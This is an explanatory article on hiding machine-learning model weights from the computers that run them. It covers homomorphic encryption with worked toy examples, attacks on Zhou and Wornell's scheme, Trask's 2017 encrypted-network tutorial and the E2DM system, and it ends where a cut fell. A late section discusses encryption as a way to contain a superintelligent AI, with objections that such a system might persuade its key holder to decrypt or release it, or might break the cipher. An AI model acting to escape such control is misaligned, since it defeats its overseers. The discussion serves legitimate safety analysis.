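# Public-key cryptography for protecting machine-learning models from the parties who run them

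## The parties, the keys and what the host can see

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. A model's owner can use it to run the model on somebody else's computers without handing the model over in readable form. The owner mainly wants to protect the weights, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives good answers. To make a prediction, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or the next word of a text, a computer multiplies the numbers of the input by the weights, adds up the products, and repeats this for each layer. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the order in which to multiply them has a working copy of the model.

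Such a prediction involves three parties. The model owner trained the model, or adapted an existing one using its own data. The host operates the computers that run the model, and may be a cloud company or a customer who insists on running it on its own premises. The user supplies the input and wants the prediction. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from a security company and an AI developer, lists what each party wants. The model owner wants to keep the weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the operations) from the host and the user. The user wants to keep the input and the prediction from the host and the model owner. The host has no secret of its own to protect, but wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot read their material.

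One organisation can fill two of these roles. A bank that runs a vendor's credit model on its own servers is both host and user. Hiding the predictions from the bank would be pointless, but the weights are still the vendor's secret. A cloud company that sells access to its own model is both model owner and host, so only the user has anything to hide from it.

Ordinary encryption protects the weights only while nobody is using them. If the model owner encrypts the file before uploading it, a thief who copies the disk gets nothing of value. But to make a prediction, the processor must multiply each weight by something, and multiplying a standard ciphertext (the encrypted form of a message) by an input gives a meaningless result. Somebody therefore has to decrypt the weights first, and from then on they lie in memory that the host's administrators can read. Homomorphic encryption avoids this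 by letting the host compute on the ciphertexts themselves. The alternative is to make the weights readable only inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip whose memory the host's own software cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic chose the hardware approach, and dismissed homomorphic encryption in a footnote as too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. They had in mind models with hundreds of billions of weights or more, and their judgment is less obviously right for small models.

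### Keys and semantic security

A symmetric scheme uses a single key to encrypt and to decrypt. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) defines a public-key scheme as one that uses a separate key for each. In the simplest arrangement for a secret model, the model owner generates the pair, keeps the secret key, and gives the host the public key along with the encrypted weights. The host can then encrypt further numbers but cannot decrypt any. Anything the host computes from those weights is encrypted under the same key, so only the model owner, as the key holder, can read the prediction, and the user has to get it from the model owner.

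*Homomorphic encryption* (Gentry, 2022), a survey for mathematicians, describes semantic security, the standard that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982 for how much a ciphertext should hide. Under this standard, an eavesdropper who has the ciphertext can work out nothing about the message that they couldn't have worked out without it. Cryptographers test this with a game. An adversary picks two messages of equal length, a challenger encrypts one of them, and the adversary guesses which. The adversary may repeat this with as many pairs as it likes, with the challenger encrypting either the first message of every pair or the second message of every pair. The scheme passes if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than chance.

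A scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way cannot pass the test. This matters for weights because many models store each one in only eight bits. A host with the public key could encrypt all 256 possible values, compare the results with the stored file, and read off the whole model. Encryption must therefore use fresh randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Even then, the guarantee covers a message's content but not its length, so the host still learns roughly how many weights there are. The guarantee also depends on the problems underlying public-key encryption being hard. Gentry points out that nobody has proved they are; confidence rests on the failure of long efforts to solve them.

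### A model with two weights

A small example shows how a host can compute with weights it cannot read. Suppose a lender scores each application on two numbers, with weights 2 and 3, and approves it if the score is above 10. All arithmetic on ciphertexts is modulo 1009, so the host keeps only the remainder after division by 1009. The secret key is s = 5. Each message is multiplied by 50 to leave room for a little error.

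To encrypt a weight w, the model owner picks a random number a and a small random error e, the noise, and computes

b = 50w − 5a + e.

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). For the weight 2, with a = 7 and noise 1, b is 100 − 35 + 1 = 66, so the host stores (7, 66). For the weight 3, with a = 11 and noise −1, b is 150 − 55 − 1 = 94, so the host stores (11, 94). To decrypt, the key holder computes b + 5a, which cancels the random part and leaves 50w + e, then divides by 50 and rounds. For the first weight, this gives 101/50, or 2.02, which rounds to 2.

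Now an application arrives with the plain input (4, 1). The host multiplies the first pair by 4 and the second by 1, and adds them:

4 × (7, 66) + 1 × (11, 94) = (39, 358).

The host sends the pair (39, 358) to the key holder, who computes 358 + 5 × 39 = 553, divides by 50 to get 11.06, and rounds to 11. This is the right score because 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11, and the lender approves the application. The method works because decryption uses the same sum for every pair, so adding pairs adds their messages, and multiplying a pair by a plain number multiplies its message by that number. The host has seen the input (4, 1), the two stored pairs and the pair it sent, but not the weights 2 and 3 or the score 11.

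The secrecy depends on the noise. Without it the first weight would be (7, 65), and a host that somehow knew this one weight to be 2 could solve 65 = 100 − 7s for the secret and decrypt everything else. The earliest proposals had a similar weakness. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested computing on encrypted data in 1978, and Gentry recalls that in some of their schemes a few encryptions of zero were enough to recover the key. Noise makes the equations inexact, so the host can't simply solve them for s. Finding s from many pairs of the form (a, a × s + e), where a and s are long lists of numbers and e is the noise, is called the learning with errors problem. Oded Regev linked its difficulty to that of old problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and as far as anyone knows it is hard even for quantum computers.

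So far only someone who knows the secret can encrypt. To make the scheme public-key, the key holder publishes some encryptions of zero, for instance (20, 910) and (31, 855), each with noise 1. Anyone can then encrypt the weight 3 by adding these two, which gives (51, 756) modulo 1009, and adding 50 × 3 = 150 to the second number, which gives (51, 906). To decrypt, the key holder computes 906 + 255 = 1161, subtracts 1009 to get 152, and divides by 50, which rounds to 3.

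With two published zeros this hides nothing, because there are only four ways to select from them. A host that subtracts (51, 756) from the ciphertext can read the 150 directly. A real public key has to contain a long list, from which the encrypting party adds up a random selection. Rothblum proved in *Homomorphic Encryption* (2011) that this kind of recipe turns any secret-key scheme into a public-key one, provided that the scheme can add encrypted bits and that the sums do not grow longer as more terms go in. One of Rothblum's two constructions publishes a list of encrypted zeros and a list of encrypted ones. The proof requires the lists to have many more entries than the ciphertext has bits, so that the ciphertext is too short to record which entries went into it.

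The numbers in this example are too small to give any security. The host can try all 1009 possible secrets, and if it assumes noise of at most 1, only s = 5 decrypts both published encryptions of zero to values close to zero. Real schemes replace s and a with lists of hundreds or thousands of entries and use a far larger modulus.

### Noise, refreshing and functions that do not fit

In the example, the host multiplied noise 1 by 4 and added noise −1, so the score had noise 3. Rounding removes the noise as long as it stays below 25, half the scale. If the host adds 26 encryptions of zero with noise 1 each, the total decrypts to 26/50, which rounds to 1 instead of 0, and the key holder gets no warning that the answer is wrong.

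Adding ciphertexts uses up this allowance slowly, but multiplying them together uses it up much faster. In Gentry's analysis of a typical scheme, each multiplication adds the noises of the two ciphertexts and multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on the size of the secret, so the noise grows exponentially with the number of multiplications in a row. If each multiplication made the noise ten times larger, the example could survive one but would fail at the second. Multiplying b + 5a by another such sum also produces a term with the square of the secret, and the host needs further published material, called an evaluation key, to turn the result back into an ordinary pair. Designers can make room for more multiplications by raising the modulus relative to the noise, but that makes the secret easier to find, and they have to compensate with longer lists and slower arithmetic.

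*Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (Gentry, 2009) overcame this limit with a technique called bootstrapping. Decryption is a calculation whose inputs are a ciphertext and the secret key. The key holder encrypts the secret key and gives the result to the host. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the host runs the decryption formula under encryption, using the encrypted key and treating the noisy ciphertext as a set of known constants. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message, whose noise depends on the length of the decryption formula, not on the old ciphertext's noise. In the example, the host would hold an encryption of 5 and compute 358 + 39 × 5 without seeing the result, but the division and rounding that follow take far more multiplications than such small numbers allow. If a scheme can run its own decryption formula plus one more operation while the noise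 stays low enough to decrypt, the host can alternate between computing and refreshing indefinitely, and cryptographers call the scheme fully homomorphic.

Bootstrapping is slow, and it requires the assumption that handing out the secret key encrypted under its own public key is safe. Gentry concedes that cryptographers do not understand this assumption very well. The designer can avoid it by using a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but must then fix the length of the computation in advance. Gentry estimated in 2022 that the schemes best suited to neural networks needed at best about 10,000 times the work of the same computation on plain numbers, without special hardware.

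Another obstacle, separate from noise, is that the host can only add and multiply, so it can compute only polynomials. Neural networks depend on functions that are not polynomials. The most common, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The lender's test, whether a score exceeds 10, is not a polynomial either, so the key holder applies it after decryption. Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) proved in *Crypto-Nets* that, for inputs within a bounded range, a polynomial can approximate any network built from continuous functions as closely as desired. The proof does not establish how complicated the polynomial must be, and this complexity is the practical difficulty. If each layer applies a polynomial of degree d, a network of l layers has degree d to the power l, so five layers of squaring give degree 32 and ten layers of cubing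 give degree 59,049. Xie and colleagues therefore advised low degrees and few layers, and suggested training a shallow network to imitate a deep one.

Later systems combined polynomial approximations with bootstrapping, which let them run deeper networks. *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025) ran ResNet-20, an image classifier with about twenty layers, on encrypted pictures using an ordinary desktop-class processor. The network correctly classified 92.2% of a standard set of small photographs, within one percentage point of the unencrypted version, and took 403 seconds per prediction. Some schemes avoid approximation by letting the host look up an encrypted value in a table, but Njungle and colleagues judge them too slow for deep networks.

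### Most systems encrypt the other side

The 403-second computation provided secrecy for the user but not for the model owner. Njungle and colleagues assume that the server holds the weights unencrypted, which they describe as typical of commercial services. Their background section nevertheless shows a user querying "an encrypted model" in the cloud, so the field's terms don't reliably indicate whether the weights are encrypted. They add that the weights could be encrypted too, but don't pursue this.

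The arrangement goes back to *Crypto-Nets*, which starts from a hospital that wants a cloud service to predict which patients will need readmission but may not disclose their files. The hospital encrypts the file, the cloud applies its own unencrypted model, and the encrypted prediction goes back to the hospital, which alone has the secret key. Ko (2025), in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, presents private machine learning in the same way, with the server learning neither the inputs nor the results. A model owner who does not trust the host needs the reverse, with the model hidden from the host.

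In the two-weight model, encrypting the user's input instead of the weights takes the same amount of computation. The user would encrypt 4 and 1, and the host would multiply the resulting pairs by a plain 2 and a plain 3. In a model with more layers, plain weights are faster because every layer multiplies encrypted values by plain numbers. If the weights are encrypted, the first layer's results are encrypted too, so from the second layer on the host has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, even if the user's input was not encrypted. According to Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, an undated post by a company that develops homomorphic encryption software, multiplying two ciphertexts is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number.

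Zama gives two other reasons for leaving the weights readable. First, if the model owner encrypts the weights under one key and the user encrypts the input under another, the scheme has to handle both keys and still produce a result that only the user can decrypt. Second, a user who may ask unlimited questions can learn a good deal about a model from its answers, even if the weights are encrypted. The company advises owners to run the model on servers they trust, which is sensible but doesn't help an owner who has to use somebody else's. When a forum member, Laser_beam, asked Zama about this in *Are model weights not encrypted?*, the company replied that it concentrated on securing the inference and did not encrypt the weights "for now".

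### Curious hosts and malicious hosts

Nearly all of these systems also assume that the host is honest but curious, meaning that it carries out the agreed computation correctly but tries to learn what it can from everything that passes through its machines. A malicious host may also change the stored data, the computation or the result. Njungle and colleagues state that their system, like most built on homomorphic encryption, does not defend against active attackers.

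The property that lets a host compute on ciphertexts also lets it tamper with them, and semantic security does not prevent this. In the example, a host that subtracts 100 from the second number of (39, 358) lowers the encrypted score by exactly 2 without knowing the score. A malicious host can also try to recover the key. Suppose it returns the pair (50, 0) instead of an honest result, and the key holder decrypts it and announces the score. The sum is 0 + 5 × 50 = 250, so the score is 250/50 = 5, which is the secret key. If the lender announces only approvals and refusals, the host learns less from each attempt but can make many attempts. Gentry describes such attacks as quite realistic, since an attacker can often observe how a key holder reacts to a malformed ciphertext. The survey's remedy is for the key holder to decrypt only after checking a cryptographic proof that the ciphertext came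 from a permitted computation. Users and suppliers of training data can also do harm, without access to the host's machines.

| Threat | Who can carry it out | In the two-weight model | Does encrypting the weights stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Any host, even an honest-but-curious one | The host reads 2 and 3 from memory | Yes, while the secret key stays out of the host's reach |
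| Reading predictions | Any host | The host learns that the score is 11 | Yes, until the key holder or the user discloses the result |
| Altering results | A malicious host | The host turns (39, 358) into (39, 258), the score falls from 11 to 9, and the lender refuses | No |
| Querying to copy the model | A user who sees the scores | The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 2 and 3, which are the weights | No |
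| Manipulating inputs | A user, or anyone who can change the input | An applicant with (3, 1), who would score 9, reports (4, 1) and scores 11 | No |
| Poisoning training data | Anyone who supplies training examples | False examples push the second weight from 3 to 5 before the model owner encrypts it | No, and the host cannot see that the weight is wrong |

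## Andrew Trask's neural network with encrypted weights, 2017

On 17 March 2017 Andrew Trask, who blogs about machine learning as iamtrask, published *Building Safe A.I.*, a tutorial on training a small neural network while its weights stay encrypted. Trask encrypts the network and leaves the data readable, the reverse of the usual arrangement, which *CryptoNets* (Dowlin, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2016) followed. The model owner keeps the secret key and sends the encrypted weights and a public key to a host that has training data, such as a company with customer records. The host trains the network on those records without being able to use it, then sends it back to the owner.

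Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The network makes a prediction, and the program subtracts the correct answer to get the error and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced it. In Trask's version the weights, the prediction and the error are all ciphertexts, so the host must do the whole step with additions and multiplications.

### Decimals, the sigmoid and division

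The encryption scheme handles whole numbers, but weights are decimals, so Trask multiplies every decimal by a fixed factor, such as 1000, and rounds. The product 0.2 × 0.5 becomes 200 × 500 = 100,000, and whoever reads the result has to divide by 1000 twice to get 0.1. Each multiplication increases the factor in the result, so the program has to keep track of it.

The network also needs the sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its formula, 1/(1 + e^−x), contains an exponential and a division, neither of which the host can compute on ciphertexts. Trask replaces it with the first four terms of its Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a curve by a polynomial:

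1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480.

At x = 1 the polynomial gives 0.7313, and the sigmoid's true value is 0.7311. At x = 2 it gives 0.90 instead of 0.88. At x = 3 it gives 1.19 instead of 0.95, which is too large to be a probability, and at x = 4 it gives 2.30. More terms would not help beyond about 3.14, where the series stops converging. Trask calls the fit very close over a fairly large range, which is true up to about 2. Training tends to push scores away from zero as the network becomes more confident, and a host that cannot read the scores doesn't notice when they leave that range.

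A host can only approximate division by an encrypted number, because the reciprocal 1/x is not a polynomial. Trask lists division, with a question mark, among the operations that might work "out of the box", reasoning that it is the inverse of multiplication, but it takes extra steps. One method starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with y × (2 − xy). For x = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, this gives 0.24 and then 0.2496, close to the correct 0.25. Each round adds two successive multiplications, and the method fails if the first guess is more than twice the right answer, so somebody has to know roughly how large the encrypted number is.

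Even dividing by a publicly known number can give the wrong answer. In the two-weight example of the previous section, (51, 906) was an encryption of 3. Dividing both numbers by 3 gives (17, 302). The key holder then computes 302 + 5 × 17 = 387, divides by 50 and rounds to 8 instead of 1. The original pair decrypted to 3 because the key holder subtracted the modulus, 1009, from 906 + 5 × 51 = 1161 before dividing by 50. After the division by 3, the key holder would have to subtract a third of 1009, which leaves about 50.7 and gives the correct answer of 1. Some schemes do shrink the modulus along with the ciphertext, but each division then leaves less room for further computation.

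Trask's networks never divide by an encrypted number. His code can divide ciphertexts by known numbers because none of its encryption functions uses a modulus. Omitting the modulus makes the demonstration easier to run, but it also leaves the encryption much easier to break.

### A public key made from binary digits

Trask used the encryption scheme from Zhou and Wornell's *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications*. They designed it for signal processing, and it encrypts a whole list of integers in one ciphertext. Most homomorphic schemes of the time encrypted each bit separately, so multiplying two eight-bit numbers took hundreds of operations. Zhou and Wornell estimated that extracting features from an encrypted image would take about 50 times the work of the unencrypted computation. Trask thought other schemes would probably be better for serious use and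 warned that this one might be less secure, but it was simple enough to explain in a blog post.

The scheme relies on key switching, which converts a ciphertext under one secret key into a ciphertext of the same message under another. The key holder prepares a table of numbers, called the key-switching matrix, and anyone who has it can do the conversion without learning either key. If the first key is trivial and leaves messages readable, the conversion encrypts the message, so the table can serve as a public key.

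A table for numbers up to 7 shows how this works. Suppose the secret is again 5, and ignore the modulus and the noise for the moment. The key holder publishes one pair for each binary digit, with a random first number a and a second number equal to the digit's value minus 5a:

- for 4, the pair (3, −11)
- for 2, the pair (7, −33)
- for 1, the pair (2, −9).

To encrypt 5, which is 4 + 1, the host adds the first and last pairs and gets (5, −20). The key holder decrypts this pair by computing −20 + 5 × 5 = 5. In the full scheme, the sender scales up the message before splitting it into digits, so that rounding can remove the noise.

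Key switching is also used after multiplication, because multiplying two ciphertexts of n numbers each gives a ciphertext of n² numbers, which another table brings back to n numbers. Only someone with the secret key can make these tables, so the model owner must decide in advance which kinds of operation the host will need. This was not a problem for Zhou and Wornell, because in their setting the key holder also chooses the computation. In Trask's setting the host chooses the data and runs the training, so the model owner must supply general-purpose tables, such as those for multiplying two encrypted lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

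### The two networks

Trask's first network learns exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is a common test because a network needs at least two layers of weights to learn it. The inputs are unencrypted ones and zeros, but from the second layer on, the host has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

The second network classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The program first uses the unencrypted reviews and their labels to select words that are noticeably more common in one kind of review than in the other. Each selected word has a row of encrypted weights, eight by default. To process a review, the host averages the rows for the words it contains, multiplies the result by a second set of encrypted weights, and applies the sigmoid. The encrypted error is the prediction minus an encryption of 1 for a positive review, and the prediction itself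 for a negative one. The host uses this error to compute the changes to both sets of weights.

In Trask's printed run, the program processed about two reviews per second, so one pass through the full set would take about three and a half hours. It classified 65.3% of the first 101 reviews correctly, and 75.6% of the 1,042 it had processed when the printout stops, a little over 4% of the set. The program predicts each review's label before training on that review, so the network could not have memorised the answer. But the program had used the labels to choose its vocabulary, which probably makes the measured accuracy somewhat too high.

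The training loop decrypts predictions only to print the running accuracy, and only after it has adjusted the weights, so removing the decryption would not change the training. A real host would have to work without it, because a program that decrypts predictions has the secret key in memory. The host then wouldn't know whether the network was improving, whether the learning rate was too high or when to stop, unless it sent encrypted predictions to the model owner and asked for the results.

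Trask also proposed passing one network through several companies. The model owner sends it to the first company for training, gets it back, decrypts it, encrypts it under a new key and sends it to the next. None of the companies can tell that the others received the same network. According to Trask, each company also keeps control over its own data, but the film-review code reveals some of that data to the model owner. The host changes the first-layer rows only for words that occur in its reviews. A model owner who compares the decrypted weights before and after training can therefore work out many of the words the host's customers used.

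### The missing noise

As printed, the tutorial's key-switching code does not protect the weights. To create the noise, the program draws random fractions between 0 and 1, multiplies them by 1 and drops everything after the decimal point, which always gives 0. The public table therefore contains exact equations, as in the small table above. Anyone who knows that the pair (3, −11) stands for 4 can compute the secret, (4 + 11)/3 = 5.

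Restoring the noise alone would not be enough. With noise 1, the pair would be (3, −10), and the same division gives 14/3, or about 4.7, which still rounds to 5. The equations become hard to solve only with both noise and a modulus, and with keys much longer than the single digit per encrypted number that Trask's code uses. He described the code as toy-like, and these shortcuts are understandable in a tutorial, but they make the run little help in estimating how much computation encrypted training would need in a secure scheme.

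Noise matters especially in training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. For each review, the host multiplies ciphertexts about five times in a row: once to get the score, three times for the fifth power in the sigmoid, and once to pass the error back to the first layer. After 1,042 reviews, the weights are the result of more than 5,000 successive multiplications. Zhou and Wornell's scheme supports polynomials only up to a certain degree, so a secure version would need bootstrapping or would have to send the weights back to the model owner regularly for fresh encryption. The printed code probably got as far as it did because it started with almost no noise.

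### Three attacks that came before the tutorial

A careful implementation of the scheme would still have had serious weaknesses. In August 2016, seven months before Trask's tutorial, the Lausanne cryptographers Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay published three attacks on it in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* and implemented all three.

Two of the attacks work because encryption uses no fresh randomness. The digits of a message determine which columns of the public table the sender adds, so the same message always gives the same ciphertext under the same key. The scheme therefore fails the test for semantic security described in the previous section.

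This becomes dangerous when someone sends one message to many recipients, each with their own public key. With the parameters of Zhou and Wornell's image example, a message consists of 128 numbers of about 50 binary digits each, or about 6,400 unknown digits, and each ciphertext gives 256 equations for them. An eavesdropper who collects slightly more than 25 ciphertexts of the same message can solve the equations by ordinary elimination, without any of the secret keys. Bogos and colleagues give the example of a company that sends the same activation code to all its customers. A model owner who encrypts one finished model separately for each of 30 customers would be vulnerable to the same attack.

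The other attack uses the carries in binary addition. Suppose an attacker can obtain encryptions of a secret number x and of x + 1. If x is even, adding 1 changes only its last binary digit, from 0 to 1, and the encryption of x + 1 equals the sum of the encryptions of x and 1. If x is odd, the addition carries into the next digit, and the encryption of x + 1 differs from that sum. In the small table, the encryptions of 4 and 1 add up to (5, −20), which is the encryption of 5. The encryptions of 5 and 1 add up to (7, −29), but 6 encrypts to (10, −44). The attacker learns the last digit of x from this comparison and can get the other digits by adding 2, 4 and so on.

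The remaining attack, a chosen-ciphertext attack, recovers the secret key itself. The attacker makes up ciphertexts, has the key holder decrypt them, and sees the results. In Zhou and Wornell's scheme, a ciphertext of n numbers encrypts a message of m numbers, where n is larger than m. The secret key is an m × n matrix whose first m columns are the identity matrix, so only the remaining n − m columns are secret. To decrypt, the key holder multiplies this matrix by the ciphertext, divides by the scaling factor w, and rounds.

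The attacker submits a ciphertext that is zero everywhere except in position m + 1, where it contains w. Decryption multiplies the key by this ciphertext, which gives w times the first secret column, and then divides by w, so the decrypted "message" is the column itself. Moving w to the next position gives the next column, and after n − m requests the attacker has the whole key. With n = 256 and m = 128, that takes 128 requests. Bogos and colleagues ran the attack with several sets of parameters, including those that Zhou and Wornell had proposed, and recovered the key. In Trask's code the secret part of the key is a single column, so one request would be enough.

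The two-weight example, in which the pair (50, 0) revealed the secret 5, is the smallest version of this attack, with m = 1, n = 2 and w = 50.

The attack requires a key holder who decrypts what the host returns and lets the host learn the result. Trask's arrangement is vulnerable to this because the host needs someone to tell it how the training is going. If the host sends one invented prediction among a thousand genuine ones and receives a decrypted score for each, it learns part of the key.

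### Stronger schemes and stricter decryption

Schemes that add fresh randomness to every encryption stop the broadcast attack and the carry attack, but decrypting whatever the host sends is still unsafe. A scheme that uses bootstrapping gives the host an encryption of the secret key, which the host could submit as its result.

The host may not even need the key to learn a weight. It can take the stored encryption of the first weight, (7, 66), add the published encryption of zero, (20, 910), and return the sum, (27, 976), as though it were a score. The key holder computes 976 + 5 × 27 = 1111, subtracts 1009, divides by 50, rounds the result and announces 2, which is the weight. The key holder would not recognise the pair by comparing it with the stored file, because adding the zero changed both numbers. Every homomorphic scheme allows this kind of disguise, because a homomorphic scheme is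 one that can add encrypted numbers.

The protection therefore has to come from rules about decryption. Refusing to decrypt odd-looking ciphertexts achieves little, because adding the same encryption of zero to the suspicious-looking (50, 0) gives (70, 910), which also decrypts to 5. Checking that the score is plausible doesn't help either, since 5 is an ordinary score.

Revealing less helps, up to a point. If the lender announces only whether the score is above 10, the host can add a known amount to the attack ciphertext and see where the answer changes. The pair (50, 250) scores 10 and is refused, and (50, 300) scores 11 and is approved. Together, these two decisions show that the secret is 5. A larger key takes longer to recover. In Zhou and Wornell's image example, the secret part has 128 × 128 entries with four possible values each, so an attacker who gets one yes-or-no answer at a time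 needs about 33,000 answers instead of 128 full decryptions. A limit on requests then becomes an obstacle, although a busy lender might normally process that many applications.

The model owner can also send decrypted results only to the user, which works if the user and the host don't cooperate. This fails when a bank runs a vendor's credit model on its own servers, because the bank is both host and user and has to see the scores. Before decrypting each ciphertext, the vendor then needs proof that it came from the agreed computation, which is the remedy in Gentry's survey.

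Another approach is to have no single key holder. In April, Dahl (2017) responded to Trask's tutorial with *Private Deep Learning with MPC*, which trains small networks using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute together on values that none of them can read alone. Dahl's protocol uses three parties and assumes that they do not collude. A model owner who distrusts one host would therefore need to find others that the first cannot persuade to collude.

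OpenMined, the open-source project Trask works for, went in the same direction. Its PySyft software began as the *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*, meant to let non-experts train encrypted networks. A later OpenMined post, *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft*, used multi-party computation instead and reported good results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

Training under homomorphic encryption has remained a small field. Colombo, Falcetta and Roveri, in *Training Encrypted Neural Networks on Encrypted Data with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, call the literature very limited, because most systems encrypt only the prediction stage and train on unencrypted data. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) still used a network with two hidden layers, and reported that the training signal in some earlier methods faded as networks became deeper.

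### Holding the key to a superintelligent system

Trask presented encryption as a way to protect commercial models and, more ambitiously, as a possible way to control an AI system far more capable than people. However intelligent such a system became, he argued, its predictions would be gibberish to anyone without the secret key. The key holder could decrypt individual predictions, which Trask thought safer, or decrypt the whole network and release it. He also argued that the entire outside world would be encrypted from the AI's perspective.

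The last claim is wrong, at least for the system in the tutorial. Homomorphic encryption hides the numbers from whoever runs the computation, but the computation is the same as without encryption. The XOR network receives unencrypted ones and zeros, and its decrypted answers are correct, which would be impossible if encryption had kept the inputs from it. An encrypted system could learn as much about the world from the same data as an unencrypted one. Trask's argument still holds for the system's outputs, which have no intelligible effect until somebody decrypts them.

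Readers who discussed the tutorial online objected that this doesn't address the main worry, that such systems may pursue something other than what people want. Keeping the outputs unreadable does not change the system's goals, and nobody knows how to read a large neural network's goals from its weights, even when the weights are unencrypted. Trask hoped for a system that could cure cancer. To use a proposed cure, the key holder would have to decrypt it and then judge whether it does what it appears to do, just as with an unencrypted system.

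The second objection was that a superintelligent system might persuade the key holder to decrypt more, or to release it altogether. One reader thought the arrangement could work if the system had almost no social skills, but added that someone might hand over the key without being asked. It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that a system would lack social skills while its other abilities were left free to develop.

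Some of the discussion around *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a later post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had learned from Trask's tutorial, concerns how much a key holder can safely decrypt. The writer considers 65,536 bits far too many, since they are enough for 8,192 characters of text, and suspects that even 256 bits, or 32 characters, would be too many. The writer accepts that the system would be useless with no decrypted bits, and wants the box only as a precaution in case somebody builds a superintelligent system anyway.

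The author also objects that Trask's scheme, like every practical one for ordinary computers, depends on a mathematical problem being hard, and a superintelligent system might solve it. The proposed alternative is a scheme for quantum computers whose secrecy does not depend on any such assumption. Even so, the author estimates a roughly 95% chance that a superintelligent system could find a flaw in the finished box. One reason is that a cipher machine from the Second World War leaked messages even though its method was provably unbreakable. In 1943 a Bell Labs researcher found by accident that a listener could recover the message from radio signals the machine gave off.

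Some readers defended a more modest use of encryption, to stop outsiders from altering an AI system before it became powerful. Encryption would make targeted changes harder, because an outsider couldn't see what any weight does, but Trask's demonstration shows that it would rule out little else. The host in the tutorial has no secret key, yet it changes every part of the network by training it on reviews and labels it chooses. If the host swapped the labels, the network would learn to call good reviews bad, and the model owner would find out only after decrypting it.

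## Encrypted model and encrypted data in one cloud: shared and separate keys

Suppose a hospital wants predictions from a company's diagnostic model, but neither has the computers to run it. A cloud company does, but the hospital is not allowed to show it patient files, and the model owner does not want to show it the weights. Both can encrypt what they have before uploading it, so that the cloud company works only with ciphertexts. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) built such a system, E2DM ("encrypted data and encrypted model"), in *Secure Outsourced Matrix Computation and Application to Neural Networks*. As far as they knew, it was the first to make predictions with both the model and the data encrypted. Their claim concerns only homomorphic encryption, since they mention an earlier system for the same situation that used secure multi-party computation and a simpler kind of classifier.

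When both the model and the data are encrypted, multiplying one by the other means multiplying two ciphertexts, which takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number. In E2DM, even the first layer requires these multiplications, and much of the design is meant to reduce their number.

### Multiplying two encrypted matrices

The weights of a layer form a matrix, a grid of numbers, and several inputs placed side by side form another. To apply the layer to all the inputs at once, the host multiplies the two matrices. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

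An E2DM ciphertext holds a list of 4,096 numbers, each in its own slot, exactly enough for a 64-by-64 matrix. The host can add or multiply two encrypted lists slot by slot in a single operation. It can also rotate a list, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (2, 3, 4, 1). It cannot directly multiply a number in one slot by a number in a different slot, and matrix multiplication needs many such products.

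Jiang and colleagues therefore rearrange the matrices to line up the numbers to be multiplied. The host leaves the first row of A in place, shifts the second row one place to the left, and so on, with entries that fall off one end returning at the other. It shifts the columns of B upwards in the same way, then multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Next it shifts all of the rearranged A one place to the left and all of the rearranged B one place up, multiplies again, and adds the results. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

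| Step | From A | From B | Product, entry by entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange | 1 2 / 4 3 | 5 8 / 7 6 | 5 16 / 28 18 |
| Shift by one | 2 1 / 3 4 | 7 6 / 5 8 | 14 6 / 15 32 |
| Add the products | | | 19 22 / 43 50 |

Each entry of the correct answer is the sum of two terms, one from each round. The top left entry gets 5 from the first round and 14 from the second.

Rotation moves every number in a list, so the host needs extra steps to shift only the second row of A. It stores A as (1, 2, 3, 4) and wants (1, 2, 4, 3). Multiplying the stored list by (1, 1, 0, 0) keeps the first row, giving (1, 2, 0, 0). Rotating the stored list one place to the left gives (2, 3, 4, 1), and multiplying that by (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 4, 0). Rotating the stored list one place to the right gives (4, 1, 2, 3), and multiplying that by (0, 0, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 0, 3). Adding the three results gives (1, 2,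 4, 3). The zeros and ones are public, so these multiplications are the kind that takes less computation, although each one still reduces how much further computation is possible.

If every entry were encrypted separately, multiplying two matrices of this size would take 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ciphertext multiplications, whereas E2DM takes 64. Jiang and colleagues measured 9.21 seconds for the whole product on a MacBook Pro with a four-core Intel Core i7 processor. Multiplying and adding took 1.16 seconds of that. The host spent the rest on rearranging and shifting, which is slow because rotating a list leaves it encrypted under a different key, and the host has to switch it back using the key-switching technique from Zhou and Wornell's scheme.

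### Sixty-four digits at a time

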